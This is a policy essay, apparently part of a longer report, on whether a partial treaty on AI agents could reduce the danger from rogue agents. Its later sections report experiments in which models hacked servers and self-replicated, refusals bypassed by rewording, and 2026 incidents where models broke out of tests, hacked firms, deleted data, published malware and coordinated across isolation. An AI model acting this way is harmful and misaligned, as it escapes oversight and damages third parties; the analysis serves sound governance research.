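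Finnemore and Sikkink's theory of norm cascades explains the growth in the mine ban treaty's membership better than its effect on mine use. More than four fifths of all states now belong to the treaty, but the states most willing to join were often those that needed mines least, so membership grew faster than the share of the danger covered. Myanmar and Russia are critical states by Finnemore and Sikkink's definition, because they have done so much of the recent mine-laying, and the cascade has not changed what their armies do.

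The norm also did not reach the third stage everywhere. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states had belonged to the treaty for 13 to 22 years when their politicians reopened the debate over the ban. Governments' wish to fit in with similar countries helps a norm spread, but it can weaken the norm once several neighbours turn against it.

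## What would a partial ban on AI agents prohibit, and who could enforce it?

Few governments would support a ban on all AI agents, because businesses already use them for ordinary work such as writing software. A treaty would have to single out the agents most likely to go rogue, that is, to act outside the control of their developer and operator. Lawyers cannot define those agents as precisely as the Mine Ban Treaty defines a mine. The United States and China, which have nearly all of the most capable models, would probably not join, but some likely members make equipment essential to the AI industry.

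### Four ways to define a prohibited agent

A deminer can tell from a device's trigger whether the Mine Ban Treaty forbids it. An AI agent is a model combined with software that lets it act, and the same model can help a pupil with homework or run a company's servers overnight, depending on how someone sets it up. A treaty on AI agents would therefore need to define what it bans by something other than the model alone.

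| Line | What would be illegal | How clear it is | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | An agent that can, for example, break into a well-defended network unaided | Depends on the test and the tools testers provide | Test a weaker version |
| Behaviour | An agent that copies itself or acquires money or computing power without permission | Clear only if investigators can see what the operator permitted | Grant broad permission in advance |
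| Autonomy | An agent that acts for too long without human approval | Depends on settings that users can change | Approve every step without reading |
| Computing power | A model whose training used more than a set number of calculations | A single number | Train more efficiently |

A limit on capability targets the danger most directly, since a weak agent cannot do much harm even when nobody controls it. But a capability test shows only what a model did with the tools and time it was given, and a later user may get it to do more. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. A developer might not learn that a model was illegal until after training it, when thieves could already copy it.

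Campaigners have mostly sought bans on AI behaviour. More than 200 public figures and over 70 organisations signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* gives impersonating a human and self-replicating as examples. With less than a month left, no such agreement appears close.

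A ban on self-replication would be hard to enforce because ordinary cloud software also starts extra copies of itself whenever demand rises. Copying is dangerous when nobody has allowed it, so an investigator would have to know what the operator had approved. Amended Protocol II, which restricts landmines, has the same weakness.

A developer can also break a behavioural rule by accident. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to capable systems that had recently circumvented testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. If every such incident counted as a violation, companies would have reason to stop looking for them. A wiser rule would ban releasing an agent known to behave this way and make reporting compulsory. Governments have not yet agreed on what must be reported. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked a UN Security Council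 meeting on 23 September 2026 for a common definition of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Autonomy is the weakest of the four lines. It is more a setting than a property of the model, and diplomats face the same difficulty with autonomous weapons. It is also what customers pay for, because an agent that stops for approval at every step saves little work.

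### Why a computing limit would wear out

Most draft treaties set limits on computing power because it is the easiest thing to measure; an early example is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would ban any new training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴.

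The limit is strict enough that the agreement would stop anyone from training another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are open-weight models, meaning the developer has published the parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. The agreement deliberately leaves existing AI in use, so people could keep building agents from these two.

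A fixed limit on computation also becomes less protective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁴ model in four years with 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²² operations. A few months later the figure would drop below 10²², and the developer would not have to tell anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computation needed by as much as about two years of typical progress.

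LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules that rely on a proxy for the real danger when that proxy stops working, and discusses computing thresholds as a possible case. MIRI would address this by also restricting research, including work on more efficient training and better AI chips. That would probably keep the thresholds useful for longer, but it would mean policing what scientists study and publish. The mine ban forbids developing mines but never had to restrict a whole field of civilian research.

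*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Inspectors can find a few huge companies more easily than they can find someone who downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and lets it run.

A workable treaty would probably combine these lines. Large developers, or anyone whose training passed a computing limit, would have to submit their agents for testing. Members would forbid the release of any agent that copied itself or broke into other systems without permission during the tests. This would be more like licensing medicines than banning mines, and stigma would be harder to build. Campaigners could show the public a mine and say that nobody should own one, but almost nobody could tell a legal agent from an illegal one by looking.

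### What the United States and China control

In late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) assumes that no middle power can match either country by itself.

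Much of the hardware is American too. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest AI data centre in operation, with an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment. A ban without the United States and China would therefore initially resemble the hypothetical case in which the eight safest actors stop and the two most dangerous continue.

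The imbalance is smaller for running agents than for building them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that using a model takes far less computing power than training it, so firms and states around the world can run even the most advanced systems once they have access. Members could not stop an American company from training a dangerous model, but they would have some say over who ran it on their territory.

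The US government controls AI models but has not let other countries share in the decisions. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes this as licensing in practice. Because the government can already do this alone, it would gain little from a treaty that let other countries judge its companies.

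On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models abroad. It does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or an app, and it exempts technology that is already public. Like the moratoria on mine exports in the 1990s, the draft restricts only exports.

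Rivalry makes the United States and China less likely to join. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained. Wagman thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this confidence without trust. A treaty that neither country joined could not give them that confidence. In November, the United States and eight partners did agree to protect AI technology and supply networks, but against risks involving China (EconoTimes, *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, 2026).

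The leading companies are more open to international oversight than their government. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI joined Anthropic in June 2026 in calling for an international AI watchdog. Mine manufacturers never asked for anything similar, although a company gives up little by supporting a body that may never exist.

Armed forces would probably be outside the rules even in member countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that AI laws often exempt defence and national security, with the European Union's AI Act as the clearest example. Trager and colleagues also limit their proposal to civilian AI, because they expect arms control to move more slowly. The mine ban, by contrast, applied mainly to armies. If a treaty on agents copied the exemptions in civilian AI laws, it would not cover an agent that a member's military built to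 attack computer networks.

### What governments have asked for so far

The governments most worried about AI have mostly asked for testing instead of a ban. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, jointly called for keeping the most advanced models under human control. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the call's launch, including Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a day later that 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. The United States and China had not joined.

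Støre compared AI companies to arms manufacturers in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), saying that the government would have stepped in if three heads of military companies had announced they were losing control of their products.

Norway's role makes sense given its part in the weapons bans. Finland, Estonia and Latvia are more surprising, because all three had left the Mine Ban Treaty less than nine months earlier. But none of these countries has a frontier AI company. Like the peaceful states that joined the mine ban first, they can support strict rules without giving up much.

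Other countries want to be sure that safety rules will not keep them from using AI. At the UN that week, Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI, and Pakistan supported slowing frontier development but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub to spread the benefits. A ban that made AI more expensive for poorer countries would have trouble attracting as many members as the mine ban did.

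So far the commitments are voluntary. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November Finland joined other governments and some of the largest AI companies in a declaration in Paris. They pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

### What the draft agreements would do about outsiders

Several proposals go further than these declarations, and they differ most in who would have to start them.

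| Proposal | Who could start it | What non-members would face |
|---|---|---|
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | A small group of countries | No sales of products that rely on uncertified AI, and no AI chips from members |
| Halt on superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China | No chips, then sanctions, and in extreme cases cyber or military attack |
| Middle-power pact | Countries with 20% of the world's output and 20% of its people | Trade restrictions that rise to full economic isolation |
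| Regional trade agreements | Groups such as ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states | Nothing |

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to license frontier developers and large data centres. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and would refuse to export chips to those countries. The proposal is modelled on aviation and shipping, where states make access to their airports and harbours depend on safety standards.

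The best feature of the proposal by Trager and colleagues is that a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could get a certificate, so enforcement would be the default. Normally each member hopes that another will punish an outsider and bear the cost. Trager and colleagues admit that the departure of a few key markets might set off a wave of exits. The rule would also work much better for AI services than for goods. Inspectors can check a tanker's ballast tanks, but they can't tell by looking at a car whether an uncertified AI agent helped to design it.

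The MIRI agreement is the most detailed of these drafts and the least suited to a partial ban. Its Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would have to approve major decisions unanimously. In a conference version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still concede that the political will does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published two months earlier, describes a slower route in which the two countries would begin with joint promises and limited exchanges of information.

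MIRI's proposed agreement would not require members to enforce its rules against non-members, but they must "assist, or not impede" reasonable efforts to stop them. Those efforts could extend to attacking a data centre if a state appeared to be building superintelligence and other measures had failed. A member could withdraw after 12 months' notice, twice the period under the Mine Ban Treaty, but would first have to help disable its own large chip clusters. The United States and China seem unlikely to accept that, and without them the agreement would have no council.

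Some campaigners against superintelligence have drafted a pact that middle powers could start without either country. It would take effect once its members had at least a fifth of the world's economic output and a fifth of its people. The European Union and Britain together come close on output but have only about 6% of the population, so they would need several large developing countries to join. Penalties would rise automatically as outsiders crossed agreed limits, and all members would impose them at the same time so that any retaliation was spread among them. The pact also includes a right of self-defence in extreme cases, though that threat is hard to believe against a nuclear power.

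Regional trade agreements are the most modest option and the furthest along. Huxiu's *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026), a Chinese adaptation of an article from Australia's Lowy Institute, describes how ASEAN is putting AI rules into a binding agreement on digital trade. A member that breaks the rules risks losing trade benefits, which gives members a reason to comply but puts no pressure on other countries.

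### Chips, data centres and customers

Members of the mine ban had nothing that Russia or the United States needed. Members of an AI agreement might. MIRI describes how narrow the supply of AI chips is:

- American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of the chips.
- TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all the processors, in only a couple of plants.
- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that etch the smallest circuits.
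- SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need.

The Netherlands could therefore do more to enforce a ban than any other likely member. It could refuse to sell or service ASML's machines unless chipmakers sold their chips only to data centres that accept inspection. That would affect American AI companies through TSMC and Nvidia. But it would work slowly, since existing factories would keep running for a while and the chips already in data centres would last for years. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so the old chips would matter even after monitored ones outnumbered them.

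The United States could also retaliate. ASML gets the light sources for its most advanced machines from a factory in California, and the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all depend on American military protection. Washington could put pressure on each separately, long before the other members had agreed on a response. The record of the weapons bans is not encouraging, since Germany would not even stop American cluster munitions in transit, and cutting off the American AI industry would cause a much bigger dispute. A coalition that includes the United States could use the chip supply as a powerful means of enforcement, but members would probably not dare to use it against the United States.

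Data centres on members' own soil are easier to control, because a government can regulate them without anyone's consent. Trager and colleagues suggest licensing any centre with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Operators would have to refuse unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models. Licensing would catch a foreign company that tried to train a banned model on rented European machines, but it would miss somebody running a downloaded agent on a handful of chips.

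MIRI sets its limit far lower, at the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. By a rough calculation, these chips running at half their top speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If training kept getting three times as efficient each year, two years from now the same chips could train an equally capable model in under three months. So this limit would also have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to visit university laboratories and small firms as well as giant data centres.

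The third means is access to customers. AI companies need buyers abroad much more than mine manufacturers did. Forethought, a research group, argues that most of what makes AI valuable, such as factories, skilled workers and trusted brands, lies outside the United States. A company that released untested agents would lose a very large market if the European Union barred its services in response. Textron stopped making cluster bombs for a similar reason.

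A sales ban would also hurt businesses in the member countries, which would have to give up some of the best agents while American and Chinese competitors kept using them. Those businesses would lobby against the treaty. The mine ban never had this problem, because no company lost customers when its government gave up landmines. Members could reduce the harm by banning only agents that failed a safety test, so that a developer could return to the market by fixing the fault.

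Open-weight models are the hardest to keep out because they may have no seller to punish, and anyone in a member country can download one in an afternoon without going through customs. China's draft controls would exempt models that are already public and make it easier to license new open-source ones for export.

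## Would such a ban lower the danger from rogue AI agents?

A ban by willing states alone would probably lower the danger only a little, because almost all the developers able to build the most capable agents are in the United States and China. Those states could achieve more by making it hard for any rogue agent, whoever built it, to get computers and money, and most measures for doing that do not require a ban.

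### Two routes to a rogue agent

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two dangers. Somebody may release a self-spreading agent on purpose, as criminals already do with computer worms, or an agent may start to spread on its own initiative.

*Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that criminals used to find exposed language models online and recruit them to mine cryptocurrency. This is ordinary crime with a better tool if the agent's owners can still switch it off, but the agent is rogue from the start if they cannot or never intended to.

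A company can also lose control of an agent while using it. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this possibility inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the companies' own agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made the deployment very resistant to security measures, but METR expected that to change within months. Companies could drop out of the study without public notice, so outsiders cannot know whether any others did.

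### What a rogue agent would need to keep running

An agent that has escaped its operator still runs on somebody's hardware, and the owner can switch the machine off. To last, the agent has to keep finding new machines. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), this requires it to work without human help, bring in enough money to cover its costs, and move or copy itself from one host to another. It could steal computing power instead of paying for it.

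The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these skills separately, with tasks such as passing the identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that on 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, while two models had success rates above 60% by summer 2025. AISI still thought that models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real-world conditions.

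In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the whole process of self-replication. The agent had to make its own plan and produce a copy that worked as well as the original. Air and colleagues report that an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters did this 70% of the time when it already had access to the second computer.

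In May 2026, Air and colleagues took away that head start, so the agent first had to break into the second computer. They counted an attempt as successful if the copy answered requests on that computer.

| Model | Type | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 81% |
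| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 33% |

The percentages exclude attempts that the model refused. The larger Qwen model, from China, refused 77 times out of 124, although the researchers could get around this by describing the task differently. The closed models copied Qwen's parameters because they have no access to their own, so those results measure hacking and installation skills, not the ability to escape from Anthropic or OpenAI.

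In another experiment, the researchers gave the smaller Qwen model one instruction and left it alone. It copied itself across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next machine. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The model runs on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

Spreading in these tests was much easier than it would be on the real internet. The researchers built the target websites themselves, gave each one a simple flaw and no further defences, and told the agent where to find them. Every target also had chips powerful enough to run the model, which few publicly reachable computers have. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines is probably the main obstacle to an agent spreading on the real internet. But these chips are becoming less scarce and models are improving, with stronger ones released since May.

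The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that persistence, the ability to keep operating despite attempts at shutdown, had appeared only in certain laboratory settings. That still seems to be true. Its finding that agents reliably failed at longer tasks was already becoming outdated. Anthropic's models broke into real systems that year during runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

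### The 2026 incidents

Four leading American developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during security tests, and AISI reported a case of its own.

| Model's developer | What happened | How the model reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four incidents, the earliest in January 2026 | A test environment had the wrong settings |
| Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems in May | The same problem |
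| OpenAI | Models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July | They got around the controls |
| Meta | Muse Spark entered another company's systems | A test environment had the wrong settings |
| Anthropic (tested by AISI) | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet | The testers had given it access |

The Google case comes from The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). According to Google, Gemini guessed login details for three websites that it thought were part of the test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a CNN report in which Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts these configuration errors with the OpenAI case, in which an agent found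 its own way out. The AISI case appears in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The most detailed account of the models' behaviour is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each test, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The instructions wrongly said that it had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed that the company was a legitimate target because it shared a name with the fictional one. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

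More worryingly, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept describing its environment as a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it was not. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real, but it continued in most replays.

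In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they misread evidence in ways that let them continue and were willing to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it has also given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

In these cases, the danger arose at the companies and their testers, before any customer had used the model. The tests ran without the usual safeguards so that the developers could see what the models could do. The model mainly responsible in the OpenAI case was meant only for internal research, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A treaty that only banned the sale or release of dangerous agents would therefore not have covered it.

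The incidents are weaker evidence about agents that try to survive. In its four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. No agent in any of the incidents is known to have kept running after its developer tried to stop it. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) similarly writes that agents have broken into other people's systems and out of their own, but that a full escape is still hypothetical.

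It is also hard to tell how common such behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only seven runs of this severity, but in most of the other transcripts the model probably had neither internet access nor a reason to attack anything. The disclosures leave out Chinese developers, perhaps because those developers control their models better, have weaker models or are less open.

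The danger may not stay inside laboratories either. Many people now let personal agents read their e-mail and shared documents. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this combination has "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs".

### Would there be fewer sources of danger?

A treaty that the United States had not joined would not have required any of the four companies to change anything. Britain could have changed how AISI runs its tests, but that was only one of several cases. If the 2026 incidents are a fair guide to which developers are likely to lose control of an agent, a ban without the United States would cover very little of the danger.

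The risk of deliberate release is spread more evenly across countries, because anyone can download an open-weight model. Each government that polices its own territory removes some of that risk, as with mines. But breaking into computers is already a crime almost everywhere, and people who ignore those laws would probably ignore a new one. The Mine Ban Treaty has the same problem with armed groups, most of which lay their mines in member states.

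A country that gives up dangerous agents is still exposed to everyone else's, because agents, unlike mines, don't stay where people put them. Once an agent can copy itself, this becomes more of a weakest-link problem, since the agent needs only a few badly protected places to survive. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that nobody would then have the authority to shut down every copy.

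The developers' risks are probably not independent either. According to Willison, the contractor Irregular was involved in tests behind the Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI incidents. When several companies share a contractor, one mistake can affect them all, so having fewer developers lowers the risk by less than it would if their risks were independent. Sharing a contractor also makes part of the problem easier to fix, because properly cutting test environments off from the internet would have prevented most of these cases. That requires careful engineering and outside checks, but not a ban.

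### Would stigma work on software?

The campaign against landmines could point to survivors and to mines that researchers had photographed and traced to a country, but an agent's break-in may leave no physical evidence. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed the break-ins. Hugging Face did notice an attack and announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own models until 20 July. If a developer needs days to recognise its own agent, a foreign government would find it much harder to prove who was responsible, especially for an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

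But a company has more to fear from a bad reputation than an army does. It needs customers, investors and insurance, and it has to persuade its engineers to do the work, because unlike conscripts ordered to lay mines, they can easily take a job elsewhere. A company can also be sued. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its experimental agents had escaped containment more than 80 times. California did not need a treaty to do this, and one case in an American court may worry an American company more than a treaty signed by forty foreign governments.

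Stigma also works only if people blame the developer. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person and obscures other issues. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested its models. Both have a point. People don't call a landmine rogue when it kills someone, and campaigners would find it harder to shame an AI company if the public saw the agent as the offender.

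AI companies' record on their own promises suggests that reputation alone is a weak restraint. Anthropic's safety policy once treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues note that the company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved the same ability into a research category, where it no longer holds up releases. Both companies made these changes as models were getting better at replicating. They may have had good technical reasons, but the changes resemble the way American governments dropped their deadlines on mines and cluster munitions when the deadlines became inconvenient.

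Stigma could even increase the danger. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to check about 141,000 test runs, and it found incidents of its own. Meta and Google confirmed theirs in the following weeks. If every such admission led to prosecution under a treaty, other companies might choose not to check their tests.

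### Copying a model and destroying a mine

The Mine Ban Treaty's clearest achievement, the destruction of stockpiles, has no good equivalent for AI. A destroyed mine can never be laid, whereas deleting one copy of a model achieves nothing if another copy exists. Copies are also easy to store, since the larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. In some of Air and colleagues' tests, the agent did not copy the parameters from its own machine, because it inferred that it could download them from a public website.

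Mine clearance is also a poor model for removing rogue AI agents. A cleared field stays safe until somebody lays new mines, but an agent can return to a server within an hour of being removed if the owner has not fixed the flaw that let it in.

A ban on trade would work differently for open and closed models. A mine's maker loses control of it once it is sold, but a company that runs a closed model on its own servers can cut off a customer who misuses it. In this respect closed models are easier to regulate than mines, and members could require any company selling to their citizens to watch for agents that try to spread. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control. AISI reports that users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that the developer cannot repair weaknesses once the parameters are on other people's machines.

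The most useful trade rule would probably be one that stops developers in member states from publishing the weights of models that can replicate themselves. The rule would do little by itself at present, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. It would also be unpopular with universities and small companies, which depend on open-weight models.

### Cutting off computers and money

A mine needs nothing after a soldier has laid it, but an AI agent needs electricity, chips and usually an account with some company. Countries that joined the ban could restrict a rogue agent's access to these things even if they had no influence on whoever built it. They could require cloud companies to verify their customers, require banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to look for accounts that no person controls, and pay to protect servers that contain AI chips.

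Claude Mythos 5 ran into obstacles of this kind. It needed an e-mail address to publish its package, and a phone number to register the address. It tried and failed to find money for a phone number, then found a free e-mail service that did not require one. Such checks work only if nearly every provider uses them, so a few careless companies outside the treaty could undo much of the effort.

A simple model shows how much coverage matters. Suppose each copy of an agent attacks n suitable servers before somebody shuts it down, and each attack has a chance p of producing another working copy. On average, each copy then leaves behind

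R = n × p

new ones. The agent spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, exactly as with an infectious disease. With invented values of n = 12 and p = 1/3, R is 4. If members host a share s of all suitable servers and protect them completely, attacks on those servers fail and R falls to 4 × (1 − s).

| Share of servers that members protect | New copies per copy | Result |
|---|---|---|
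| 0% | 4 | Spreads quickly |
| 50% | 2 | Still spreads |
| 75% | 1 | Holds steady |
| 90% | 0.4 | Dies out |

Members would need to protect more than 1 − 1/R of the servers, or 75% here. They would probably fall short without the United States, where so much of the hardware is. If owners everywhere found and shut down each copy in half the time, n would fall to 6 and R to 2, and protecting just over 50% of the servers would be enough. In the model, copies waste their attacks on protected servers. An agent that could recognise and skip protected servers would keep spreading among the rest, although the members' own servers would stay safe.

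The hardest part of stopping a rogue agent is acting fast enough. In Air and colleagues' tests, a copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the typical company took ten days to discover an intruder, according to a 2024 industry report that they cite. An agent could make hundreds of attempts in that time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) therefore recommends constant monitoring and response teams prepared in advance. It also warns that sanctions and lawsuits may have no effect on an agent that nobody controls. They can still influence the people who might build or release one, so a ban has to take effect before the agent escapes.

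Sharing incident reports takes fewer resources than any of these measures and helps even if few countries join. After the Hugging Face incident, METR urged companies to log such cases systematically and to let independent investigators examine the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Member countries could make both a condition of doing business with them. If one company reports how an agent got in, everyone using the same software can fix the flaw. This part of defence is close to a best-shot problem, in which the outcome depends on the best single effort, so it matters little if some countries stay out.

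Governments could do all of this without banning any agent, and the United States might join an agreement on incident reports that it would never join if a ban were included. A treaty could still help by requiring members to keep funding this work in years when nothing goes wrong.

### Drexler's alternative to agents

If members gave up the most capable agents, they would need something else to defend themselves with. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered a possible answer in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). AI research mostly produces systems that do particular tasks, and he expected these to grow into a wide range of services, including the development of new services, that together could do anything a general agent could. Each service would have a limited job, budget and time to finish. He thought people were wrong to picture advanced AI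 as a single agent with long-term goals of its own.

In computer security, for example, one service could read a program and list its flaws, a second could write repairs and a third could test them. None of these would need a bank account, a memory of earlier jobs or permission to enter other people's machines. Drexler argued that even if somebody built a dangerous agent, a world that already had very capable security services in place need not be vulnerable to it.

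This fits a partial ban well, since members could forbid the agents and keep the services. The main difficulty is that customers like being able to hand an agent a whole project, and a company that has to assemble ten separate services will often lose to a competitor that uses one agent.

The 2026 incidents show a second difficulty, which is that giving an agent a narrow assignment is not enough. In all four of Claude's cases, it had a limited task and did the damage while trying to complete it. OpenAI reported that agents with different assignments, which it had tried to keep apart, found ways to communicate and took on one another's goals. The limits on what a service can reach have to hold even when the model tries to get around them, and in these tests those limits failed. Drexler's proposal still looks sensible, but it depends on the same isolation that the best-funded AI companies did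 not achieve.

Members without frontier agents could probably defend themselves against ordinary attackers. Air and colleagues cite research in which small open-weight models with well-designed tools matched frontier models on some hacking tasks. Such models could also help defenders, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether one wants to exploit it or repair it. Defenders can also read their own code and unplug their own machines. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when criminals can easily use it. During that time, members could use the best available services to find and repair their weak points.

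Treaty members would be in a worse position against an agent much more capable than anything they had. A defensive service that waits for a person to approve each step may be too slow, and one that acts alone within seconds begins to resemble the agents the treaty forbids. Members could buy protection from American companies instead, but the US government could cut them off at short notice, as it showed in June 2026 with its export controls on Anthropic's models. Governments that felt defenceless would be tempted to leave, as Finland and its neighbours left the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty would need an exemption for defensive systems from the start, and its drafters would have to keep developers from using the exemption to build banned agents.

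### Starting without the major powers

Supporters of a partial ban can reasonably argue that the alternative is no treaty at all. The major powers can block agreement in any forum that decides by consensus, as they did over autonomous weapons. Somebody also has to write the first definitions, train the first inspectors and learn which rules companies can actually follow. If a disaster then changed minds in Washington or Beijing, a tested text would be ready, and governments tend to act quickly after a disaster and copy what already exists. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and Anthropic says it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing frontier development. A treaty would give people inside these companies, and legislators in their countries, a written standard to cite.

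Members could also start modestly, by banning only the release of agents that fail a safety test. Few honest businesses would mind losing this option. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's point about starting with the most committed states applies, because a small group can agree on stricter tests than a large one.

Opponents have two good replies. The first is that a ban would move the work to places that take less care. A developer, a cloud company or a team of safety researchers can leave a member country far more easily than an army can. Members would then have fewer experts and less influence over the companies that remained. AISI can examine frontier models partly because British law lets it run them. A badly written ban could stop this testing, unless it had an exemption like the one that lets members of the Mine Ban Treaty keep mines for training.

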